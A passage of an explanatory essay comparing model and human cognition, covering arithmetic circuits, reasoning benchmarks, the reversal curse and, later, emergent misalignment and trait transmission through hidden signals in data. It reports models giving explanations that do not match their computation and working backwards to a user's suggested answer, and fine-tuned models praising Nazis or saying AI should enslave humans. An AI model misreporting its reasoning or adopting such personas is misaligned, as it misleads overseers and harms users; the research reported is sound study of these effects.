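A much smaller network learned a stranger method, adding numbers by rotation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where 0 comes after 112, much as 1 comes after 12 on a clock face. Adding 8 and 7 on a clock this way means turning the hand 240 degrees from 12 to reach 8, then another 210 degrees. The total, 450 degrees, is one full turn plus 90 degrees, so the hand points to 3.

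*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out how the network does this. It turns each number $a$ into the cosine and sine of an angle $\omega a$, and combines two numbers through identities from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b.$$

It then gives every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

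In practice, one angle does not separate the correct answer clearly enough from wrong ones. With steps of 1/113 of a turn around the circle, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998. With steps of 30/113, the same answer scores about −0.10, but other wrong answers come close to 1. The network adds the scores for several angles, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

Like a pocket calculator, the network gives predictable answers using unfamiliar steps, but nobody designed the network's steps. There are only 12,769 possible questions, and a network that has learned the method properly answers nearly all of them correctly.

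Large models may add in a related way. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three language models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and add by combining two helices. A number's distance along the helix gives its rough size, and its angle around the helix can give its last digit. This resembles the two paths Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition.

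*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into work that finds an orderly algorithm and work that finds a "bag of heuristics", rules of thumb that together produce the right answer. The rough estimate in Haiku fits better with the heuristics. The paper's own account of addition in Llama 3 8B is meant to connect the two lines of work. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, which sounds more like the school method. But these groups work largely independently, and something else in the model seems to handle the carrying.

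Networks can learn to carry when they multiply. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. The model stored the number to be carried in these spaces. The paper suggests that large models lack an explicit carry because their training data never forced them to learn one. If so, their unfamiliar methods come at least partly from the training data, rather than from something all networks share.

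### Explanations that do not match the process

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked it how it got there. It described the school method of carrying the 1 from 15. They also traced the model's answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of a carried 1.

Lindsey and colleagues say the model's explanation of how it adds differs from its actual calculation because it learns to explain and to add in different ways. It learns to explain arithmetic by imitating its training text, in which people describe carrying. It learns to add through adjustments that make its answers more accurate. Nothing in the training requires the explanation to match the calculation. In another of their examples, a user suggested an answer to a harder problem, and the model worked backwards from it, inventing an intermediate result that would lead to that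 answer.

People do this too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their choices and offer whatever reason seems plausible for that kind of choice. Lindsey and colleagues think the model does something similar.

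A false explanation doesn't by itself make a model unlike people. People explain their preferences and impressions least accurately, but Haiku misdescribed a calculation that most people can describe accurately. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper can see the 1 they carried, and would be right to mention it.

The mismatch would matter less if the model wrote out its working before answering, because a carried 1 in the text can affect the next digit, as it does on paper. Reasoning models write out long passages of working first, so they can follow the school method even if they would not use it to answer at once. But writing out the steps does not guarantee that they will, since the model that worked backwards from the suggested answer also wrote out its steps.

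### Changing familiar tasks

Researchers can test whether a model relies on remembered answers, without looking inside it, by changing a familiar task so that those answers no longer help. For example, they can ask for sums in base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6 and "10" means seven. To add 25 and 36, a person adds 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one seven and four, so they write 4, carry 1, and end with 64. Someone used only to base 10 would say 61. A person who understands carrying can learn the base-7 method in a few minutes, though they will be slow and make some mistakes.

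*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and co-workers, 2023) reported that GPT-4, then the leading model, was far less accurate at adding in base 9 than in base 10. Reasoning models have since narrowed this gap, but it persists in the smaller ones. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on problems in base 7 and base 10, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40 percent of the base-7 multiplication problems.

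Those two figures differ in both base and operation, so comparing them exaggerates the effect of the base. But the base does matter, because the models failed to solve more problems in base-7 multiplication than in base-10 multiplication. Performance can also drop abruptly as the numbers get longer. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters failed to solve 6 percent of the three-digit base-7 multiplications and 74 percent of the four-digit ones.

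The models may still have a procedure. The smallest model solved only 8 percent of three-digit base-7 additions at the first attempt, but 98 percent within 32 attempts. If it had an 8 percent chance at every problem on every attempt, it would have solved about 93 percent. This looks more like an unreliable procedure that applies to nearly all the problems than a memory of a few answers. All eight models have openly available weights, and the largest has 120 billion parameters, so the study does not show how the strongest commercial systems would do. Those systems also often hand long calculations to a calculator program.

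In another part of the study, four DeepSeek models got 36 percent of a set of mathematics problems right. When their prompts also contained the answer to an unrelated problem, they got 57 percent right. The unrelated answer would not help a person, but the longer prompt also told the models to think step by step, which may explain the improvement. Even so, few people would expect a student to improve that much after being given the same instruction.

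In *GSM-Symbolic*, Iman Mirzadeh and co-workers at Apple (2024) varied the names and numbers in school word problems from a standard test. Scores varied more than they should have if the models were following the same reasoning each time, and they mostly fell when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores further. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then twice the first number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the correct total of 190. A hurried pupil might make the same mistake, reasonably assuming that teachers include numbers for a reason.

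These results are from 2024, and by 2026 such school problems are no longer much of a challenge for leading models. Small reasoning models still show the weakness when the problems are changed more drastically. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a test in which problems contained rules that contradict ordinary facts. The scores of two models trained by reinforcement learning fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent for the model with 7 billion parameters, and from 64.2 to 36.0 percent for the one with 3 billion. In their written reasoning, the models went back to what they had memorised instead of applying the new rule.

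The reported result is good evidence that these models rely on recall when they should reason from the premise. It is weaker evidence that they differ from people, because it includes no human scores, and people also find it hard to set aside what they know.

### How many moves is too many?

The best-known dispute about such tests began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed as puzzles grew. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The models did well with a few disks and failed completely with more. Near the point of collapse, they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their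 length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

Within days, Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. The models had to write out every move, and the longest puzzles needed more text than the models were allowed to produce. When asked for a short program that would print the moves, they did well. He also pointed out that the test had counted the models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, because a boat for three cannot take six or more pairs across under the rules.

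Lawsen is right about the impossible puzzles, but the limit on output length explains less of the models' failures. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) at ten tokens per move. The models that failed at ten disks could write up to 64,000 tokens.

Ordinary slips might explain more. Suppose that a solver, human or machine, makes a mistake on one move in a thousand and never corrects it. The chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi perfectly is then $0.999^{127}$, or 88 percent, with seven disks, 36 percent with ten, and practically zero with fifteen. We should therefore expect a sudden collapse on long puzzles from any solver that is very good but not perfect at each move, and the collapse doesn't show whether the solver understands the puzzle.

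Later work fits this explanation. In 2025, the MAKER system solved without a mistake a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. According to Liu and colleagues, MAKER splits a long task into very small steps and uses voting among model outputs to catch errors.

One of the Apple results is harder to explain as slips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contained few examples of the river puzzle at that size. People also find river crossings confusing, but someone who had just watched the model make 31 correct moves would probably expect it to manage 11. The number of moves is a poor guide to how well a model will do if its training text covers one puzzle much better than another.

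### Believable conclusions

There is also evidence that language models, like people, tend to accept a flawed argument when its conclusion is true. For example, many people accept this argument: all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but the premises don't establish it. The flaw is easier to see in another argument of the same form: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, so mice are insects.

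Jonathan Evans and colleagues measured this effect, known as belief bias, in 1983. People accepted 89 percent of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56 percent of valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Believability made a larger difference for invalid arguments, where the figures were 71 and 10 percent.

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that several language models, like people, judged arguments more accurately when the logic agreed with what is believable. The models' confidence was also somewhat related to how long people took to answer, which suggests that similar arguments are hard for both.

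This could mean that people and models share a process. Anyone who has learned a lot about the world has reason to distrust an argument with an absurd conclusion, since usually one of its premises is false. A learner that relies on this habit will make mistakes when a psychologist asks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But the models also learned from text by people who accept bad arguments for conclusions they like. Predicting such text well would produce the same bias even in a system that worked quite differently inside.

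The answers alone are not enough to choose between these explanations. Researchers could test them by training a model on text from which badly argued but believable conclusions had been removed. If the model still showed the bias, imitation of those arguments could not be the whole cause. Lampinen and colleagues found that large models did much better than people on the Wason selection task, where people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. The models also made different mistakes, which is evidence that they and people don't use exactly the same process.

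Whatever the cause, people can predict a model's mistakes on this kind of question reasonably well by expecting it to accept believable conclusions too easily. If the cause is imitation of human writing, these predictions would be less reliable for subjects on which people have written little.

### When a different method gives a different answer

A difference between two processes affects prediction only where they give different outputs. The school method and the two-path method both give 95 for 36 + 59, so a person who wrongly believes that the model carries the 1 will still predict its answer.

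A pupil and a model can make the same mistake. A pupil who forgets the carried 1 gets 85 instead of 95. A model that estimates the sum at 88 instead of 92 also gets 85, because that is the nearest number ending in 5. In 42 + 37, the pupil has no carry to forget, but a model that estimated the sum at 86 would answer 89, which is ten too many. In this simplified picture, forgetting a carry always makes the pupil's answer too low and can happen only in sums with carrying, while the model's answer can be too high or too low in any sum.

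In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, add three ten-digit numbers at a time. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it needs the carry into each column before it has written the digits further right. They propose that it estimates the "carry potential", the sum of everything to the right of a column, measured in units of that column. Rounding this quantity down gives the correct carry. When the true value is close to a whole number, a small error in the estimate can push it across that number, so the model gets the wrong carry and writes a digit that is off by one.

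In 2,499 + 3,500, the digits to the right of the thousands column are 499 and 500. They add up to 999, so the carry potential for the thousands column is 0.999 and the correct carry is 0. A small overestimate would push the carry potential past 1 and turn the answer from 5,999 into 6,999. In 2,786 + 3,768, the same digits add up to 1,554, giving a carry potential of 1.554. This is far enough from both 1 and 2 that a small error would not change the carry, and the answer is 6,554.

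Suppose the errors in the estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 (a figure chosen only for illustration). The model would then get the thousands digit wrong about half the time in the first sum, and about four times in a million in the second. A schoolchild would find the first sum much easier, because no column reaches ten, while the second requires three carries. The two methods give the same answer whenever they both work, but the sums that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Real models have no trouble with four-digit sums, so this example shows only the kind of difference to expect. But Wen and colleagues found that the model's errors were concentrated where the carry potential was close to a whole number.

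They also report that simple classifiers, given the model's internal activity, could often recover the correct digit even when the model wrote a wrong one. By comparing two of these signals, they corrected some of the mistakes. In Firestone's terms, part of the problem is performance rather than competence.

Knowing how a model gets addition wrong does not tell us how it gets multiplication wrong. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications to answer without any working. For the model they studied most closely, Qwen3.5-2B, the carry-potential account fitted two-digit problems worse than a flat line. Its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1 percent. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote was still odd or even to match the correct one 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for guessing. So for 47 × 36 = 1,692,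 a wrong answer is more likely to be 1,672 than 1,682, although 1,682 is closer.

Hardly anyone would predict this pattern of multiplication errors by imagining a person at work, and studying one model would not be enough to predict the errors of others. The pattern was absent in similar-sized models from Meta and Google, though Bolton and colleagues suspect that these models may have been too inaccurate to show it. Even in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which got more of the multiplications right, only 69.5 percent of the wrong tens digits followed the pattern.

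## What models learn from new experience

The arithmetic experiments tested models that had already finished training. Their training used far more text than any person could hear or read, which suggests that models also learn differently from people.

### How much language?

Children hear an estimated 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by the age of twelve, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Developers of leading commercial models seldom publish how much text they use, but Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Assuming three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, over 300,000 times the upper estimate for a twelve-year-old.

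This comparison leaves out what children learn from sources other than words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that by the age of four a child has taken in about fifty times as many bytes through sight as the largest language models' training text contained. Much of that visual data is repetitive. Children born blind also learn to talk, so sight can't be the whole explanation, though touch, sound and people who respond to them may all help.

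Evolution supplies information too, but the genome can store far less than a large collection of text. It has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, while 27 trillion words would fill more than 100,000 gigabytes. The genome could still greatly reduce the number of examples a child needs by providing an inductive bias that suits the world.

Networks can also learn some things from far fewer than trillions of words. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) notes that models trained on about as much text as a child encounters can do well on grammar tests. His own experiment tested whether such models learn words as children do.

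### One marble from a new bag

Suppose someone opens several bags of marbles and finds that the marbles in each bag are all one colour, though the colour differs from bag to bag. If the first marble from a new bag is red, they will expect the rest to be red. The belief that every bag has a uniform colour is what Goodman called an overhypothesis, a generalisation about generalisations.

Children seem to form a general expectation that objects with the same name have the same shape. Two- and three-year-olds who learn a name for a new object extend it to things of the same shape, not the same size or texture. In a 2002 study by Linda Smith and colleagues, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for categories defined by shape, and then began to extend other new names by shape.

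Cacioli trained small transformers from scratch on sentences of made-up words, such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Every blicket is "mundi", a shape, while the words for its colour and texture vary. The models learned 32 kinds of object, each with its own shape. For nouns from training, they always preferred the right shape word to a wrong one. For new nouns, they were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, which is about chance.

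Cacioli concludes that the models memorised examples without forming the general rule, but the main test can't show this. The models had to choose between two shape words for a new noun, without being given an example of the thing it names. Even a child who fully understood that names go with shapes would have to guess.

Another test was fairer because it first gave the models one example, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing". The correct shape word's average rank among the models' guesses then rose from 5.65 to 4.28. But it rose almost as far, to 4.33, when the models were asked about a different new noun. The example had made the shape word more likely in general, without linking it to zulls.

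This is a failure, though it may come partly from how the models encode words. Training had never adjusted the numbers that represent the new nouns, so the models processed all of them almost identically, whereas a child can hear that two new words are different.

A version where some kinds of object had a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape gives better evidence of a shortcut. The models chose the right texture word 98 to 100 percent of the time when the usual sentence pattern came before it, but only 14 to 24 percent of the time when they had just the noun. They seem to have relied more on the sentence pattern than on the noun. A Bayesian model designed to form overhypotheses recovered the rule about shape from the same sentences, so the text contained the information the models needed.

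The largest of these networks had 25.6 million parameters, whereas even small commercial models have billions. We can't tell from their scores how a larger model would do with one example. Cacioli thinks size is unlikely to matter because all three sizes he tried scored the same, but no learner could have passed that test.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the parameters

Large models can learn new facts in two ways. Developers can fine-tune them, which changes their parameters. Or a user can put the facts in the prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged and affects the answers only while they remain there. Researchers call the second method in-context learning.

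The difference is clearest in the effect that Berglund, Tong and colleagues named in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in thirty wordings, with the name and description always in the same order. For facts with the description first, the largest model was right 96.7 percent of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but 0.1 percent of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For facts with the name first, it was right 50.0 percent of the time in the trained order and zero percent in reverse. Larger models did no better than small ones on the reversed questions, and adding other facts that appeared in both orders didn't help.

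The model had not even become slightly more inclined towards the right name. For a description $B$ and two people $A$ and $A'$, probabilities that are consistent with one another must satisfy

$$\frac{P(A\mid B)}{P(A'\mid B)} = \frac{P(B\mid A)}{P(B\mid A')}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(A')}.$$

Suppose that training on "Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" raises the probability of the description, given Hawthorne's name, from one in a million to one in two. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the composer is Hawthorne rather than some other person should then rise 500,000-fold, if the prior odds of the two names and the probability of the description given the other name don't change. In the experiment, the correct name remained no more likely than a random one when the model was given the description.

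Berglund and colleagues suggest that the training loop causes this. When the name comes first in the text, the error measures how well the model predicts the description from the name. Each training step therefore changes what the model produces after the name, but the error does not depend on whether the model can produce the name after the description.

Yet models can reverse a sentence when it is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the whole set of celebrity statements in its prompt, and it answered the reversed questions almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned the same model on the same statements, it scored close to zero, although guessing among the four names offered would have scored 25 percent. The fine-tuned model did worse than chance because it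 preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the question was.

A model fine-tuned on a company's staff handbook may give different answers from a model that has the handbook pasted into its prompt. Someone who assumes that both have "read the handbook" would not expect this difference.

Fine-tuning doesn't always fail so completely. Lampinen and colleagues also built a network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuned models reversed these facts more often than chance, perhaps because they could also infer the answer from related facts. For example, learning that eagles have wings can help a model connect eagles with birds.

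People also find some things, such as the alphabet, harder to recall backwards. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as the one they found in models, and someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually say who the first woman in space was. Models aren't automatically able to reverse a sentence in the prompt, either. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, a 2025 paper, examines this problem in small models similar to GPT-2.

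### Has the reversal curse gone away?

In 2023, GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify Tom Cruise as her son.

The gap has since narrowed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It checked whether each model could complete a fact in its original passage, then asked about the fact in both directions. For the facts it could complete, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 percent of the questions in the original direction and 74 percent of the reversed ones. When it could reason before answering, the gap fell from 9 percentage points to 2.

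These figures can't be compared directly with the 2023 ones, because the questions are different. A fact on Wikipedia may appear elsewhere in the opposite order, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model reversed anything. The tests with invented celebrities avoid this problem.

On multiple-choice questions, the models did no worse in the reversed direction. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the association in both directions but have trouble retrieving it, much as a person does with a name on the tip of the tongue. A simpler explanation is that a model can check each option using only the forward link, from the band to the club. If one option is "Oasis", for example, the model can use what it learned about Oasis to check whether the band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

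Reasoning may help in the same way. In an example from *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), a model trained to reason aloud about the invented celebrities proposed several names, then checked each against what it remembered about that person. This improved its answers, but they were still worse than when the facts were in the prompt.

Changing the training objective also helps. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. Other methods hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to restore them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested two of these. One used networks that see the words on both sides of a gap. The other gave ordinary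 left-to-right models a sentence with a gap and trained them to write it out in full. The table gives the percentage of reversed questions each answered correctly.

| Facts | Two-sided networks | Left-to-right models with gaps | Either, if the first name is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense objects | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

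The last column shows that the methods work only if training sometimes makes the model predict the first name from the rest of the sentence, which is what the reversed question requires. Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a single internal record of each fact that worked in both directions, and didn't find one. The pattern of activity for a fact was far from the pattern for its reverse, as if the model had stored two separate facts. Their test could have missed a more complicated link between the two. But the results suggest that a model can stop making the mistake without treating "A is B" and "B is A" as one fact, the way people seem to.

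### Learning rules by acting

Prompts and training sets don't specify what a learner should try next. Players have to decide this for themselves in ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of interactive environments, similar to simple video games, whose rules the player has to discover by acting. People can solve all of them. When the test was released, the best model scored 0.50 percent, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

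Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra from 3 September: 62.7 percent on the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent on one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's prompt.

Later results showed within six months that the March score was not proof of a lasting difference between people and machines. The two September scores differed even though both were for the same model on the same day, so much of what looked like an inability to learn the rules in the standard set-up must have come from how the set-up handled the record of the game. Firestone would call that a failure of performance, not of competence.

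Even a perfect score would not show that the model learns as people do. If it is learning from its prompt, it loses what it learned once that text is gone, whereas a person who has worked out a game can usually still play it the next day. The scores also don't show how the model found the rules, or how much it had trained on similar games. The foundation itself does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Anyone trying to predict the model's behaviour has reason to ask about the set-up as well as the model.

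### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Fine-tuned models can generalise too little, as with the celebrities, but they can also generalise much too far. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known case, which Jan Betley and co-workers first published in February 2025 and extended in *Nature* the following January. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security hole that neither the request nor the answer mentioned.

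The model learned the task and wrote insecure code in response to more than 80 percent of new requests. Its behavior also changed in conversations unrelated to programming. In reply to harmless questions, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised Nazi ideology. On a set of selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways nobody had asked for, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this broader change emergent misalignment.

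Three comparisons helped to find the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not develop the same misconduct, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. Nor did models that had learned to comply with harmful requests. In the most informative comparison, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class, and the misconduct again did not appear. Because the code was identical, the difference must lie in what the request implied about whoever wrote the answer, since giving insecure code to a teacher who asks for it is helpful and slipping it into a stranger's program is not.

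How far the behaviour spreads depends on the model and the training examples. With insecure code, it was almost absent in weaker recent models but reached about 50 percent in GPT-4.1. Other researchers trained chat models, some with only half a billion parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport, and found misalignment rates of up to 40 percent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 0 to 40.7 percent. One guess is that weak models can't tell insecure code from ordinary code but can recognise bad medical advice, which would explain why model size matters more with insecure code.

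Misalignment also depends on the form of the question. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python code, which looks more like the training examples, misalignment rose in every model they had trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. A model could therefore pass a test that uses only ordinary questions and still misbehave in a slightly different format.

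### Outdated bird names

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported that the same thing happens with harmless examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asks for the name of a bird species and the answer is a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. Afterwards, the model often behaved as if it were still the nineteenth century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said the US has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889.

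A model trained to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. Another, trained to name Israeli dishes whenever a user asked for a dish, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The researchers repeated some of the experiments on open models and got similar results, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1.

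Someone who memorised a list of old bird names would still know that the US has 50 states. But a person who found those names in an undated letter would probably guess that it dated from the nineteenth century, and would expect the writer to be impressed by the telegraph. The model makes a similarly sensible inference about whoever wrote the answers it was trained on, but it seems strange that it then answers as that writer would.

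### Does the model adopt the simplest character that fits?

The researchers explain the bird result with Bayes' rule. Suppose the model could take on three characters: a modern one, a nineteenth-century one, and one that is modern except when naming birds. Suppose also that the modern character gives an outdated name in one answer out of a hundred, and the other two do so in half their answers. Each example of an outdated name then multiplies the odds of either of those two, relative to the modern character, by 50. After ten examples the factor is $50^{10}$, or about $10^{17}$.

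But the examples do nothing to separate the nineteenth-century character from the one that is old-fashioned only about birds:

$$\frac{P(\text{19th century}\mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{only birds}\mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{19th century})}{P(\text{only birds})}.$$

As with the colour and shape rules for ripe oranges, the result depends entirely on which explanation the model favoured beforehand. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 favoured the nineteenth-century explanation because it is simpler. The model was trained on a great deal of text by people from that century, and presumably on none by anyone who writes like a Victorian only about birds.

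Some independent evidence supports this. The researchers cite earlier work by Turner and others, which found that a model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Learning this took a larger change to the model's parameters than becoming generally misaligned did, for an equally good fit to the examples. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes further work in which models trained on different harmful subjects changed internally in nearly the same direction. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that adding that direction to a normal model's internal activity made up to 50 percent of its answers misaligned, and that removing it from a misaligned model stopped the misaligned behavior. We would expect these results if "generally bad" were already a simple setting that training can reach.

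The explanation also fits the insecure code that a user had asked for, because a helpful character would have written it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a different account in its subtitle, which is that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety alignment, the training that makes a model refuse and avoid harm. Erosion may contribute, but it can't be necessary, because Betley, Warncke and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had never had such training. Erosion also would not explain why a model's output puts the number of states at 38.

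Other results fit this explanation less well. If GPT-4o had simply adopted a malicious character, it is odd that only 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. It is also odd that so much depends on whether the question looks like code, since a general character should appear in any format. The researchers say that a "persona" in their sense is a set of behaviours with a common assumption behind them and need not be one coherent person. That is more realistic, but it makes the explanation harder to refute, because almost any mixture of behaviour would count.

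The researchers say they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. A stronger test would change which interpretation of the examples is simplest for the model. Researchers could first train a model on many texts by modern people who use outdated names only for birds, and then fine-tune it on the 208 examples. If the explanation is right, the model should be much less likely to respond as if it were in the nineteenth century.

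### Traits passed on through numbers

Models sometimes pick up a trait from training examples that show a reader no sign of it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed one copy of the small model GPT-4.1 nano, the "teacher", to prefer owls. They had it continue lists of numbers and removed anything that was not in the right format. Then they fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the "student", on the numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

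Numbers from a teacher without that instruction did not have this effect, nor did numbers from teachers that preferred other animals. The results were similar for other animals, for trees, and when the teacher wrote short programs instead of numbers. The effect was less consistent in open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, where it did not appear for some animals, and nobody knows why.

Misalignment can pass from model to model in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write lists of numbers, and removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of teachers that were not misaligned. The researchers also had the misaligned teacher write solutions to school mathematics problems, and kept only correct solutions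 with no sign of misalignment. A student trained on these gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time, while the rate for comparison students was less than 1 percent.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different models. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same parameters. The effect also disappeared when the researchers put the numbers in the student's prompt instead of training the student on them. So the effect depends on training a network built like the teacher, not on a message about owls that any capable model could find in the numbers.

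The researchers prove a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and one small training step moves the teacher's by $\Delta$. The student now learns to imitate one of the teacher's outputs, on any subject at all. Let $g$ record how strongly that output depends on each parameter. The teacher's step has changed the output by about $g\cdot\Delta$, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. To copy the change, the student's parameters move by $\varepsilon\,(g\cdot\Delta)\,g$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The student's move then agrees with the teacher's to the extent of

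$$\Delta\cdot\varepsilon\,(g\cdot\Delta)\,g = \varepsilon\,(g\cdot\Delta)^2,$$

and a square is never negative.

Suppose the model has only two parameters, the teacher's step was $\Delta = (3, 1)$, and the output changes with the parameters at rates $g = (1, -1)$. The teacher's output changes by $3 - 1 = 2$, so the student moves by $\varepsilon(2, -2)$. The student's second parameter moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two steps is $\varepsilon(6 - 2) = 4\varepsilon$, which is positive. If the teacher's step increased its preference for owls, the student's step will slightly increase the student's preference too, even if the output was a list of numbers. A student with different starting parameters has a different $g$, so the argument no longer applies.

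The theorem covers one small training step and doesn't establish how large the effect will be. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training, so it fits the teacher trained on insecure code better than the owl teachers, which had only an instruction in their prompt.

This kind of transmission resembles the adversarial examples in which Ilyas and colleagues found patterns that people overlook, but those patterns carried over between networks of different designs. It is closer to Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which fooled one network but not another of the same design that started from different random weights.

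Another experiment also complicates the idea that models adopt the simplest character that fits their training examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on lists of numbers that an "evil" model had continued, and GPT-4o became misaligned. Numbers such as 666 and 911 came up often, so the examples may have suggested a malicious character. But if GPT-4o also wrote the lists, as it did in the comparison experiments, some of the effect may have come from patterns unrelated to the numbers' meaning.

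### Did anyone see it coming?

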